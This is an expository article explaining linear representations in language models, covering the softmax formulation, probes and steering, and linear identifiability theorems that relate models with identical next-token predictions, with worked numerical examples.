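# Identifiability and emergence as explanations of linear representations in language models

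## What are linear representations, and what about them needs explaining?

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible word is to come next in a text. It represents words and texts as vectors, which are lists of numbers that can be pictured as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept has a linear representation when it corresponds to a direction in that space. Gender is the standard example. The step from the vector for "king" to the vector for "queen" points in nearly the same direction as the step from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists reports of such directions for plurals, translation, the sentiment of film reviews, truthfulness and many other concepts. These directions form as the model is trained to predict text, without developers building them in.

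### The softmax model

The units of text are tokens: words and fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A next-token predictor consists of two functions. The function $f$ turns a text $x$ into its embedding $f(x)$, a vector of $d$ numbers that the network computes in its final layer. The function $g$ assigns to each token $y$ an unembedding $g(y)$, a vector of the same length that sits in the output layer. (Older work often uses "embedding" for the vector of a single word at the input of the network. Here it means $f(x)$, for a text of any length.) The probability of token $y$ after text $x$ is then

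$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}$$

The dot product multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, which gives every token a score. The exponential makes the scores positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Together, these two steps are called the softmax. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) shows that decoder-only transformers, the design behind most large language models, fit the formula. In these networks, all the complicated computation is inside $f$.

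For two tokens after the same text, the sum in the denominator cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, their log-odds, is simply

$$\log \frac{p(y_1 \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot \big(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\big)$$

Log-odds of 0 mean equal chances, and each increase of 0.69 doubles the odds. Predictions depend only on the differences between unembeddings, so adding the same vector to every $g(y)$ doesn't change them.

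Some linearity is therefore present by design. For any two tokens, such as "king" and "queen", moving along the direction $g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})$ in the embedding space shifts the odds from the first to the second. But the formula does not imply that the same direction also shifts the odds from "man" to "woman", or from "roi" to "reine". Each pair could have had its own direction, so it is surprising that so many pairs share one.

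Training works by maximum likelihood. The training procedure adjusts $f$ and $g$ so as to raise the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens that really do come next in a large body of text:

$$\max_{f,\,g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_t \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\Big]$$

The vectors enter this objective only through the probabilities. Two models with the same probabilities get the same score, whatever their vectors look like.

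### Parallel differences, probes and steering

People have meant at least three different things by calling a concept linear. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) separates them and defines each. It starts with a concept that has two values, such as male and female, and that one can change without changing anything else about the output. Pairs of tokens that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen", are its counterfactual pairs.

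The oldest of the three properties is parallelism. Marconato and colleagues give an example in which the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Park and colleagues define a concept $W$ as having an unembedding representation $\bar g_W$ if, for every counterfactual pair, $g(y_1) - g(y_0)$ equals $\alpha\,\bar g_W$ for some positive number $\alpha$, which may vary from pair to pair. It must be positive because a step from female to male should point the opposite way from a step from male to female.

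Concepts can also be measured with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates of an embedding, plus a constant, that predicts whether a text has some property, such as being in French or in Spanish. Researchers usually fit the weights to labelled examples. If a concept has an unembedding representation, that representation also gives a probe. Substituting $\alpha\,\bar g_W$ into the log-odds formula gives log-odds of $\alpha\, f(x)\cdot \bar g_W$ for every counterfactual pair, so the direction is the same for all pairs and only the scale $\alpha$ changes. A fitted probe can differ from this one. For example, if the French texts in a sample were mostly about men, a fitted probe for French could also pick up maleness, while $\bar g_W$ would not.

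Finally, steering means adding a vector to the embedding to change what the model predicts. Park and colleagues define the right vector through pairs of texts that differ in what they imply about one concept $W$ and no other, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". If the differences between the embeddings of all such pairs are positive multiples of a single vector $\bar f_W$, that vector is the embedding representation of $W$. They prove that $\bar f_W \cdot \bar g_W$ is then positive, while $\bar f_W \cdot \bar g_Z$ is zero for every concept $Z$ that can vary independently of $W$. If $W$ is gender, replacing $f(x)$ with $f(x) + c\,\bar f_W$ therefore raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" in proportion to $c$. It does not change the log-odds of "King" against "king", because capitalisation can vary independently of gender.

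Park and colleagues looked for all this in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a model that Meta released in 2023. They tested 27 concepts: 22 from a standard collection of analogies, four pairs of languages, and common versus uncommon synonyms. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the remaining pairs and measured how far the left-out pair pointed along it. The counterfactual pairs lined up with the direction substantially better than random word pairs did for every concept except the relation of a thing to its part. This finding is weaker than the definition requires, because alignment can be better than random and still be quite noisy. The French-versus-Spanish direction, computed from single words and their translations, also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the gender direction did not. To test steering, they used the prompt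 "Long live the", for which the model's most likely next word was "king". At a steering strength of 0.2 in the gender direction, the most likely word was "queen", and at 0.4 "king" had dropped out of the top five.

The definitions apply only to concepts that have two values and can be expressed by pairs of single tokens. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that a concept such as truthfulness has no such pairs. The definitions also cover only the final layer, because that is where the softmax formula applies. Lee and colleagues object to the habit of citing the final-layer proofs to support claims about intermediate layers, where most experiments find the clearest linear structure.

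### From word vectors to a hypothesis

Interest in such structure is much older than large language models. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) traces it back to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1986 and to Jeffrey Elman's simple language models of 1991. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), made it famous. They trained recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word, on 320 million words of broadcast news, and took each word's vector from the input layer. They then tested the vectors on 8,000 questions of the form "good is to better as rough is to what?". To answer this one, they subtracted the vector for "good" from the vector for "better", added the result to the vector for "rough", and looked for the word with the nearest vector. Their largest vectors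 gave the right answer 39.6 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right a small fraction of a percent of the time, and vectors from latent semantic analysis, an earlier statistical method, reached at most 16.5 percent. The researchers were struck that these regularities were a by-product of maximum-likelihood training, in a model with no built-in knowledge of grammar or meaning.

The score depends a lot on the test. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors from 2014, reportedly scored 75 percent on one set of analogies and under 30 percent on a larger one.

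According to Lee and colleagues, the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" caught on after a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, which stated it as the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The strong form of the claim is that every feature a network uses is a direction, and the weak form is that some are. Known exceptions, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle, count against the strong form. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the failed case was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and texts for which they make each claim. The texts matter because the 2026 work on conversations found that the linear representation of a question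 can flip during a dialogue in which the model's answers change. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and argue that the hypothesis is really a family of claims, which differ in which changes to a model's vectors count as only changes of description.

### Same predictions, different vectors

A model's log-odds stay the same if we replace every unembedding $g(y)$ with $A\,g(y) + b$ and every embedding $f(x)$ with $A^{-\top} f(x)$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix, $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of its inverse, and $b$ is any fixed vector. The two matrices cancel in the dot product, and $b$ drops out when we subtract one logit from another. As Park and colleagues observe, training therefore can't determine which of these versions is right.

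Suppose that, in two dimensions, the step from "king" to "queen" is $(1,0)$, the step from "man" to "woman" is $(2,0)$, the step from "king" to "roi" is $(0,1)$, and some text has the embedding $(3,1)$. The three log-odds are 3, 6 and 1. Applying the matrix with rows $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ to the unembeddings leaves the two gender steps as they are and changes the language step to $(1,1)$. With the matching change, the embedding becomes $(3,-2)$, and the log-odds are again 3, 6 and 1. The two gender steps are still parallel, as they would be after any such matrix, but the angle between gender and language has shrunk from 90 to 45 degrees. Probes and steering vectors also carry over, though Yao and colleagues stress that they change by different rules and so are different kinds of object, even if a computer stores both as a row of $d$ numbers. A difference between two embeddings changes with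 the embeddings' own matrix, while a probe on them changes with that matrix's inverse transpose.

Matrices keep parallel differences parallel, but there is at least one other source of freedom. We can give the same model a third coordinate that is zero in every unembedding and takes any values in the embeddings. This coordinate contributes nothing to any dot product, so no prediction changes. But if the embeddings in each of two pairs of texts used to differ by $(1,0)$, the differences may now be $(1,0,5)$ and $(1,0,-7)$, which are not parallel. The two models make identical predictions, but only the original has the linear property. There is even more freedom below the final layer, because the formula does not constrain how a network computes $f(x)$.

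Even so, trained models seem to have a surprising amount in common. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a linear map between the unembeddings of two Llama 3 models, then uses a steering vector from the model with 1 or 3 billion parameters to steer the one with 8 billion. The same method worked among GPT-2 models. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) took vectors that set the language of a smaller Gemma 2 model's replies and applied them to a larger one. This worked for some languages but had little success for others. Models from one family are closely related, and the two models in each pair make different predictions, so the evidence is suggestive at best, but it suggests that trained models vary much less than the formula allows.

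### Sharing and presence

Linear properties raise two questions. The first is whether, when two models give the same next-token probabilities after every text, a linear property of one must also be a property of the other. The second is why a trained model has the property in the first place. Marconato and colleagues call the subject of the first question "ubiquity" and that of the second "origins". They address ubiquity with identifiability theorems, which establish how far a model's predictions fix its vectors. They leave the question of why and how linear properties come about, "if they do at all", to future work.

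It is easy to confuse the question of why linear structure is present in models with the question of why models with the same predictions agree on it, because an answer to either sounds like an explanation of why linear structure is everywhere. Marconato and colleagues remark that their definitions apply to any strings, including gibberish, so one can ask whether the step from "1fv0sywi" to "eq2op3te" is parallel to the step from "tqsqil2h" to "khdo5zof". Presumably it is not, in any model. All models with the same predictions could agree on this without having any parallel structure to explain. Conversely, if some quirk of the training method produced parallel differences, that would explain why they are present in the models people train, but a model with the same predictions and a different history might still lack them.

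Work on presence therefore starts from different premises. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) assume that hidden two-valued concepts underlie both a text and its next token. They then ask what vectors gradient descent, the standard training method, produces when it fits a softmax model to such data. Their argument is about data and training, neither of which is part of the question about sharing.

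Jiang and colleagues write that linear representations "emerge" in training. Here the word means only that linear structure develops in a model that nobody designed to have it, whatever the model's size and however gradual the process. In discussions of scale, "emergence" often refers instead to an ability that small models lack and larger ones acquire abruptly. The early results of Mikolov and colleagues fit the first sense. Their analogy score rose steadily with vector size, from 16.2 percent with vectors of 80 numbers to 28.5 with 320, 34.7 with 640 and 39.6 with a composite of 1,600, in networks that were tiny by present standards.

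## What do identifiability theorems prove about next-token predictors?

Statisticians call a model identifiable when its distribution determines its parameters. If $p_\theta$ is the distribution that a model produces with parameters $\theta$, the classical definition requires that $p_\theta = p_{\tilde\theta}$ imply $\theta = \tilde\theta$. Neural networks almost never meet this requirement, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes $\theta$ but not the function that the network computes.

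A weaker requirement is identifiability up to an equivalence relation $\sim$, which is a consistent rule for treating different things as the same. A class of models is identifiable up to $\sim$ if $p_\theta = p_{\tilde\theta}$ implies $\theta \sim \tilde\theta$. How informative this is depends on the relation. If $\theta \sim \tilde\theta$ just means that the two models have the same distribution, then every class of models is trivially identifiable up to $\sim$. For next-token predictors, the useful relations compare the functions $f$ and $g$ rather than the weights inside the network, so models that differ only by swapped neurons count as the same.

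### From hidden sources to language models

The method comes from independent component analysis, a branch of statistics for recovering hidden sources from observed mixtures of them. For a long time, it had guarantees mainly for linear mixtures, because many different sets of sources can produce the same nonlinear mixtures. Work from 2016 onwards showed that observing an additional variable can rule out most of these alternatives. *ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to models that score a pair of observations by the dot product of two neural networks' outputs. Its model gives the probability density of one variable, such as an image, conditional on another, such as the image's label.

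The theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues has two conditions. The network for the image must be differentiable with a full-rank Jacobian, and there must be $d+1$ labels whose vectors differ in $d$ linearly independent directions. Any two models with the same distribution then have image vectors that differ only by an affine transformation. In a language model, the next token replaces the image and the preceding text replaces the label. The first condition then cannot be met, because the vocabulary is finite and a function on a finite set has no derivative.

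Roeder, Metz and Kingma prove their theorem without using derivatives in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020). They describe ICE-BeeM as concurrent work and had presented an early form of their result in 2019. The theorem covers any model whose probabilities are a softmax over dot products, which includes GPT-2, GPT-3, ordinary image classifiers and BERT, a model that fills in blanked-out words. It does not cover word2vec, a 2013 word-vector program, which applies a further nonlinear function to the score.

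### The linear identifiability theorem

Let $(f, g)$ and $(\tilde f, \tilde g)$ be two next-token predictors with the same vocabulary and the same dimension $d$. For any reference token $y_0$, let $g_0(y) = g(y) - g(y_0)$ be the difference between the unembeddings of $y$ and $y_0$. A model satisfies the diversity condition if its embeddings $f(x)$ and its unembedding differences $g_0(y)$ each span the whole $d$-dimensional space.

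Suppose that $(f,g)$ satisfies the diversity condition and that the two models give the same next-token probabilities after every text. Then there is an invertible $d \times d$ matrix $M$ such that, for every text $x$ and every token $y$,

$$f(x) = M \tilde f(x), \qquad g_0(y) = M^{-\top}\, \tilde g_0(y)$$

Two models related in this way are linearly equivalent. The previous section produced linearly equivalent models by changing a model's vectors by a matrix, which left its predictions unchanged. The result here is the converse, that if two models make identical predictions, some matrix accounts for the whole difference between them.

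The proof needs only school algebra and a little about matrices. It starts from the log-odds. If the two models agree on every probability, they agree on the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of $y$ and $y_0$. The softmax denominators cancel, which leaves

$$f(x)\cdot g_0(y) = \tilde f(x)\cdot \tilde g_0(y) \qquad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y$$

The dot product of the embedding $f(x)$ with each $g_0(y)$ is a log-odds. Both models assign the same next-token probabilities, so they produce the same dot products, even though their $f(x)$ and $g_0(y)$ vectors may be quite different.

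By the diversity condition there are $d$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_d$ whose differences $g_0(y_1), \dots, g_0(y_d)$ are linearly independent. Let $L$ be the $d\times d$ matrix with these vectors as its columns, and let $\tilde L$ be the matrix with the other model's differences for the same tokens. The $d$ equations then become a single one:

$$L^\top f(x) = \tilde L^\top \tilde f(x)$$

Since the columns of $L$ are independent, $L^\top$ has an inverse, and multiplying by it gives

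$$f(x) = L^{-\top}\tilde L^\top \tilde f(x) = M\tilde f(x), \qquad M = L^{-\top}\tilde L^\top$$

$M$ does not depend on the text $x$, so the same linear map relates $f$ and $\tilde f$ for every text, even though both are deep networks and the relation might have been curved or varied across regions of the space. This is because $d$ independent linear readings determine a vector of $d$ numbers, and the formula for reconstructing the vector from its readings is the same for every text.

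$M$ must also be invertible. Otherwise every $f(x)$, as an output of $M$, would lie in the same subspace of fewer than $d$ dimensions, which diversity rules out. Roeder and colleagues reach the same conclusion by assuming that both $L$ and $\tilde L$ are invertible, whereas Marconato and colleagues require only one of the two models to satisfy diversity.

What remains is the unembeddings. Substituting $M\tilde f(x)$ for $f(x)$ in the equality of log-odds gives

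$$\tilde f(x)\cdot\big(M^\top g_0(y) - \tilde g_0(y)\big) = 0 \qquad \text{for all } x$$

The vectors $\tilde f(x) = M^{-1}f(x)$ span the whole space, so only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them. Therefore $\tilde g_0(y) = M^\top g_0(y)$, which is the second half of the theorem rearranged.

In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, with "king" as the reference token, the original model's differences for "queen" and "roi" were $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the altered model's were $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. So $L$ is the identity, $\tilde L^\top$ has rows $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and $M$ equals $\tilde L^\top$. $M$ maps the altered embedding $(3,-2)$ to the original, $(3,1)$. Anyone with both lists of unembeddings can calculate $M$ from just $d$ tokens and then translate the embedding of every text.

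The theorem fixes only the differences between unembeddings. Roeder and colleagues claim slightly more in their appendix, that $g(y) = B\,\tilde g(y)$ for some invertible matrix $B$. This cannot be right in general, because adding one fixed vector to every unembedding changes no probability, and a matrix usually cannot reproduce such a shift. Their row reduction drops the constant, but the error has no important consequences. If the model is diverse, embeddings cannot be shifted in this way without changing the probabilities, because adding a nonzero vector $c$ to every $f(x)$ would change each token's score by $c \cdot g(y)$, which varies from token to token.

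### How demanding is diversity?

For the unembedding differences to span $d$ dimensions, the vocabulary needs at least $d+1$ tokens, and language models have many more. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) conclude that GPT-2 easily satisfies the condition because it has about 50,000 tokens and its embeddings have about a thousand dimensions (768 in the smallest version).

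Having enough tokens is necessary but not sufficient, because even 50,000 vectors can all lie in one lower-dimensional subspace. Roeder and colleagues argue that this has probability zero when a network starts from random weights and updates them step by step. That is correct for the starting weights, but for a trained network it is more a reasonable expectation than a proof, since training could in principle push the vectors towards a subspace.

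The literature also contains two versions of the condition for embeddings. Marconato and colleagues use the one above, which requires the embeddings themselves to span the space and is enough for the theorem. Nielsen and colleagues use a stronger version, which requires the differences $f(x) - f(x_0)$ from the embedding of some reference text to span the space. The distinction matters for networks whose output layer adds a separate constant, or bias, to each token's score. To write such a network in the softmax form, Marconato and colleagues give every embedding an extra coordinate that is always 1 and put the biases in the matching coordinate of the unembeddings. The embeddings can still span the enlarged space, but their differences cannot, because the extra coordinate cancels in the subtraction.

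The conclusion can fail without diversity. In a counterexample from Marconato and colleagues, three tokens have the two-dimensional unembeddings $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Three tokens are enough by count, but their differences from the first token, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, lie on one line, so no log-odds depend on the first coordinate of the embedding. Adding a cosine wave to that coordinate gives a second model with exactly the same predictions, but no matrix maps the straight rows of embeddings in the first model to the wavy rows in the second.

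### Without diversity or equal dimensions

The theorem also applies only to models of equal dimension. This limitation matters more in practice, because developers choose the dimension freely, and GPT-2 alone comes in several widths. Marconato and colleagues prove a more general result that requires neither equal dimensions nor diversity. They find the part of each model's space that affects its predictions and compare only those parts.

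Let $\mathcal F$ be the span of a model's embeddings and $\mathcal G$ the span of its unembedding differences. (Script letters stand for subspaces, plain capitals for matrices.) The orthogonal projector $P_{\mathcal F}$ is the matrix that sends each vector to the nearest point of $\mathcal F$, and $P_{\mathcal G}$ does the same for $\mathcal G$. Two more subspaces follow from these:

$$\mathcal M = \operatorname{Im}(P_{\mathcal F}P_{\mathcal G}), \qquad \mathcal N = \ker(P_{\mathcal F}P_{\mathcal G})^{\perp}$$

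$\operatorname{Im}$ denotes all the outputs of a matrix, $\ker$ all the vectors that it sends to zero, and $\perp$ all the vectors orthogonal to a given subspace. Equivalently, $\mathcal M$ is the orthogonal projection of $\mathcal G$ onto $\mathcal F$, and $\mathcal N$ is the orthogonal projection of $\mathcal F$ onto $\mathcal G$.

Only the components in these shadows affect predictions:

$$f(x)\cdot g_0(y) = \big(P_{\mathcal M} f(x)\big)\cdot \big(P_{\mathcal N}\, g_0(y)\big)$$

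To see why, suppose we split an embedding into its part in $\mathcal M$ and a remainder. The remainder lies in $\mathcal F$ and is orthogonal to the projection of $\mathcal G$ onto $\mathcal F$. A vector in $\mathcal F$ has the same dot product with a vector in $\mathcal G$ as with that vector's projection onto $\mathcal F$, so the remainder is orthogonal to $\mathcal G$ and has zero dot product with every unembedding difference. The same argument with the roles of $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$ exchanged shows that the remainder of $g_0(y)$ is orthogonal to $\mathcal F$.

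$\mathcal M$ and $\mathcal N$ always have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. It equals the number of dimensions the embeddings span minus the dimension of $\mathcal F \cap \mathcal G^\perp$, the part of $\mathcal F$ orthogonal to every unembedding difference.

A three-dimensional case makes this concrete. Let $e_1, e_2, e_3$ be the three coordinate axes, and suppose that the embeddings span the plane of $e_1$ and $e_2$, while the unembedding differences span the plane of $e_1$ and $e_3$. The projectors are

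$$P_{\mathcal F} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad P_{\mathcal G} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad P_{\mathcal F}P_{\mathcal G} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The product keeps the first coordinate and deletes the others, so $\mathcal M$ and $\mathcal N$ are both the line along $e_1$. The count agrees: $\mathcal F$ has two dimensions, $\mathcal G^\perp$ is the line along $e_2$, which lies in $\mathcal F$, and $2 - 1 = 1$. (Marconato and colleagues use the same two planes as an example, but by a slip they print the projector onto the plane of $e_2$ and $e_3$ in place of $P_{\mathcal G}$. The line that they arrive at is nevertheless correct.)

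In this model, an embedding has the form $(a, b, 0)$ and an unembedding difference has the form $(c, 0, h)$, so the log-odds are $ac$. For example, the embedding $(3, 7, 0)$ and the difference $(2, 0, 5)$ give log-odds of 6, which stay the same if we change the 7 to $-100$ and the 5 to 1,000. But some changes outside $\mathcal M$ do alter the predictions. Giving the embeddings a nonzero third coordinate $d$ would change the log-odds to $ac + dh$.

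In this example $\mathcal M$ is the intersection of the two planes, but that can't be its general definition because it fails when the subspaces meet at a slant. Suppose, in two dimensions, that all embeddings are multiples of $(1,0)$ and all unembedding differences are multiples of $(1,1)$. The two lines meet only at the origin, yet an embedding $(a,0)$ and a difference $(c,c)$ give log-odds of $ac$, so the predictions vary. Here $\mathcal M$ is the line spanned by $(1,0)$, $\mathcal N$ is the line spanned by $(1,1)$, and the effective complexity is 1.

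Two models, possibly of different dimensions $d$ and $\tilde d$, are extended-linearly equivalent if they have the same effective complexity and there are $d\times\tilde d$ matrices $M$ and $N$ with

$$P_{\mathcal M} f(x) = M\,P_{\tilde{\mathcal M}}\tilde f(x), \qquad P_{\mathcal N}\, g_0(y) = N\,P_{\tilde{\mathcal N}}\,\tilde g_0(y), \qquad M^\top N = P_{\tilde{\mathcal M}}P_{\tilde{\mathcal N}}$$

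for every text and token. $M$ must map $\tilde{\mathcal M}$ onto $\mathcal M$ invertibly, and $N$ must do the same from $\tilde{\mathcal N}$ to $\mathcal N$. The last of the three equations makes the two changes cancel in the dot product, as $M$ and $M^{-\top}$ did before. Theorem 5 of Marconato and colleagues then holds without further conditions on the two models, apart from a shared vocabulary:

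$$p_{f,g} = p_{\tilde f,\tilde g} \iff (f,g)\ \text{and}\ (\tilde f,\tilde g)\ \text{are extended-linearly equivalent}$$

The right-to-left direction follows by substitution. The log-odds depend only on the projected vectors. Substituting the first two equations into the dot product puts $M^\top N$ in the middle, and the third equation reduces the product to $\tilde f(x)\cdot\tilde g_0(y)$. The log-odds are therefore equal for all tokens, so the probabilities are equal too.

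The left-to-right argument follows the earlier proof, except that the stacked matrix of unembedding differences may not have an inverse. The readings therefore can't always recover the whole embedding, but they can still recover its part in $\mathcal M$. This is because a vector in $\mathcal M$ that gives a reading of zero on every difference is orthogonal to $\mathcal G$, hence to the projection $\mathcal M$, and hence to itself, so it must be zero. Since the two models share the same readings, fixed linear formulas convert $P_{\tilde{\mathcal M}}\tilde f(x)$ to $P_{\mathcal M}f(x)$ and back, so the two subspaces have equal dimension. Marconato and colleagues write these formulas with a pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix as far as possible, and then repeat the procedure with texts in place of tokens to get $N$.

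The three-dimensional model above is extended-linearly equivalent to a model with one-dimensional vectors. Where the large model has the embedding $(a,b,0)$ and the difference $(c,0,h)$, the small one has the numbers $2a$ and $c/2$. Their product is $ac$, the same as the inner product in the large model. The matrices $M = (\tfrac12, 0, 0)^\top$ and $N = (2,0,0)^\top$ relate the two models and satisfy the definition's requirement that $M^\top N = 1$.

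Effective complexity is therefore a property of the distribution, not of a particular model. This also follows directly from a table with a row for every text, a column for every token, and the log-odds of that token against $y_0$ in each cell. Models with the same predictions have the same table. Its number of linearly independent rows is the effective complexity, so a model with fewer dimensions cannot produce the distribution. A diverse model uses all of its $d$ dimensions, so no model with the same predictions can have fewer. If another model with the same predictions also has $d$ dimensions, all the projectors become the identity and $N$ becomes $M^{-\top}$, which gives the theorem of Roeder and colleagues as a special case.

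The "if and only if" means that the models related to a given model in this way are exactly those with the same distribution. Any feature shared by all models with a given distribution must therefore survive every change that extended linear equivalence allows. If trained models resemble one another more closely than that, something other than their shared distribution must be the cause. The theorem assumes exactly equal probabilities after every text, which separately trained models never quite have. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a near match, by the standard measure, is not always enough.

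### "Linear" between models and inside one

In "linear identifiability", "linear" describes the map from one model's vectors to another's. That is separate from whether either model represents gender, or anything else, as a direction. Marconato and colleagues warn against confusing linear equivalence between models with the linear properties of a single model, and small examples show that each can occur without the other.

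Let the unembeddings of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" be $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(3,2)$, and let two texts have the embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. This model is diverse, so the theorem applies, and every two-dimensional model with the same predictions is linearly equivalent to it. But the step from "king" to "queen" is $(1,0)$ and the step from "man" to "woman" is $(3,1)$. These are not parallel, so the model has no common gender direction.

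The previous section's model with an idle third coordinate is an example of the reverse. Its two gender steps are parallel, so it has a linear property, but most models that make the same predictions are not linearly equivalent to it.

The proofs use only the softmax formula, equality of the probabilities and, in the earlier theorem, diversity. They don't refer to meaning, grammar or training. The theorems have consequences for linear properties, because a change that acts as a matrix on the relevant subspaces preserves some of them, but deriving those consequences requires separate definitions and proofs.

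### Angles and lengths

Two representations that are "the same up to a linear map" can differ by more than a rotation, since most invertible matrices stretch and shear the space as well as turning it. The two conditions are easy to confuse, and Khemakhem and colleagues themselves write that their result keeps the boundaries between classes consistent "up to a global rotation", which understates how much the representations can differ.

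Suppose that two models are linearly equivalent, with $f(x) = M\tilde f(x)$. The dot products between vectors of the same kind are then

$$\tilde f(x)\cdot\tilde f(x') = f(x)^\top (MM^\top)^{-1} f(x'), \qquad \tilde g_0(y)\cdot\tilde g_0(y') = g_0(y)^\top MM^\top g_0(y')$$

The lengths and angles of the transformed embeddings match those of the original model for all texts and tokens only if $MM^\top$ is the identity, that is, if $M$ is a rotation or a reflection. In general, $MM^\top$ can be any symmetric positive definite matrix. If two embeddings do not lie on one line through the origin, a suitable $M$ can give them any positive lengths and any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees.

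This affects cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two vectors are, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and $-1$ for opposite ones. For example, suppose three texts have the embeddings $(1, 0.2)$, $(1, -0.2)$ and $(-1, 0.2)$. The cosine similarity of the first text is 0.92 with the second and $-0.92$ with the third. Multiplying the second coordinate of every embedding by 25 and dividing the second coordinate of every unembedding by 25 leaves all predictions unchanged. But the embeddings become $(1,5)$, $(1,-5)$ and $(-1,5)$, and the first text's similarity is now $-0.92$ with the second and 0.92 with the third. The next-token distribution is the same in both cases, so it provides no basis for preferring either set of similarities.

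Ratios of length along a single direction are the same in all linearly equivalent models. If the step from "man" to "woman" is twice the step from "king" to "queen" in one diverse model, it is twice that step in the others. Dot products between an embedding and an unembedding difference are also the same, since they are the log-odds. Park and colleagues' result about steering holds in all versions of a diverse model because it pairs a vector from the embedding side with one from the unembedding side, and the changes to the two cancel. A right angle between the unembedding directions for gender and for language can change from one version to another.

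Khemakhem and colleagues prove stronger guarantees for models of a different design. If the features take all non-negative values and no others, or if the model also includes the square of every feature, then under further technical conditions the matrix can only reorder the coordinates and scale each by its own factor. Standard language models have neither modification. Even these guarantees leave the angles undetermined, because they still allow each coordinate to be scaled separately, as in the multiplication by 25.

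## When do all models with the same predictions share a linear property?

A linear property describes the vectors inside one model, while the theorems of the previous section start from predictions. Marconato and colleagues connect the two by restating linear properties as conditions on next-token probabilities. If a model has a property exactly when its probabilities meet such a condition, then either all models with those probabilities have the property or none do. Angles between vectors can't be restated this way, so models with the same probabilities can have different angles.

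### Parallel differences are proportional log-odds

Consider a toy language with four words, "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", and three texts that one of these words will continue. Suppose the next-word probabilities have the following log-odds:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(king/queen) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| log(man/woman) | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| log(king/man) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

These numbers determine all the probabilities. After the first text, for example, "king" and "man" each have a probability of about 40 percent, "queen" 15 percent and "woman" 5 percent. The second row is twice the first, so any text that makes "king" more likely than "queen" also makes "man" more likely than "woman", and the logarithm of the probability ratio is twice as large for the second pair.

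A two-dimensional model can produce this table. Its embeddings for the three texts are $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(-1,2)$, and its unembedding differences are

$$g(\text{king})-g(\text{queen})=(1,0),\quad g(\text{man})-g(\text{woman})=(2,0),\quad g(\text{king})-g(\text{man})=(0,1)$$

The dot products reproduce the nine entries. The two gender differences are parallel in this model, and we want to know whether they must be parallel in every other model that gives the same table.

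The answer depends on what "parallel" means. Marconato and colleagues call two vectors $u$ and $v$ parallel in a subspace $\Gamma$ if $P_\Gamma u = \beta P_\Gamma v$ for some number $\beta \neq 0$, where $P_\Gamma$ is the orthogonal projector onto $\Gamma$. The subspace that matters here is $\mathcal N$ from the previous section, the part of the unembedding space that affects predictions. Their Lemma 8 is that $g(y_0)-g(y_1)$ and $g(y_2)-g(y_3)$ are parallel in $\mathcal N$ if and only if there is a $\beta\neq 0$ such that, for every text $s$,

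$$\log\frac{p(y_0\mid s)}{p(y_1\mid s)} = \beta\,\log\frac{p(y_2\mid s)}{p(y_3\mid s)}$$

To prove it, let $u$ and $v$ be the two differences and let $w = u - \beta v$. By the log-odds formula, the equation above is the same as $f(s)\cdot w = 0$. This holds for every text exactly when $w$ is orthogonal to $\mathcal F$, the span of the embeddings. The differences are parallel in $\mathcal N$ when $P_{\mathcal N}w = 0$, which means that $w$ is orthogonal to $\mathcal N$. Since $w$ is a combination of unembedding differences, it lies in their span $\mathcal G$, so its dot product with $f(s)$ equals its dot product with the projection $P_{\mathcal G}f(s)$. These projections span $\mathcal N$, so $w$ is orthogonal to every embedding exactly when it is orthogonal to $\mathcal N$, which proves both directions.

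The equation in the lemma contains only probabilities. It holds for the probabilities in the table with $\beta = \tfrac12$, so the two gender differences are parallel in $\mathcal N$ in every model of this distribution, whatever the model's dimension.

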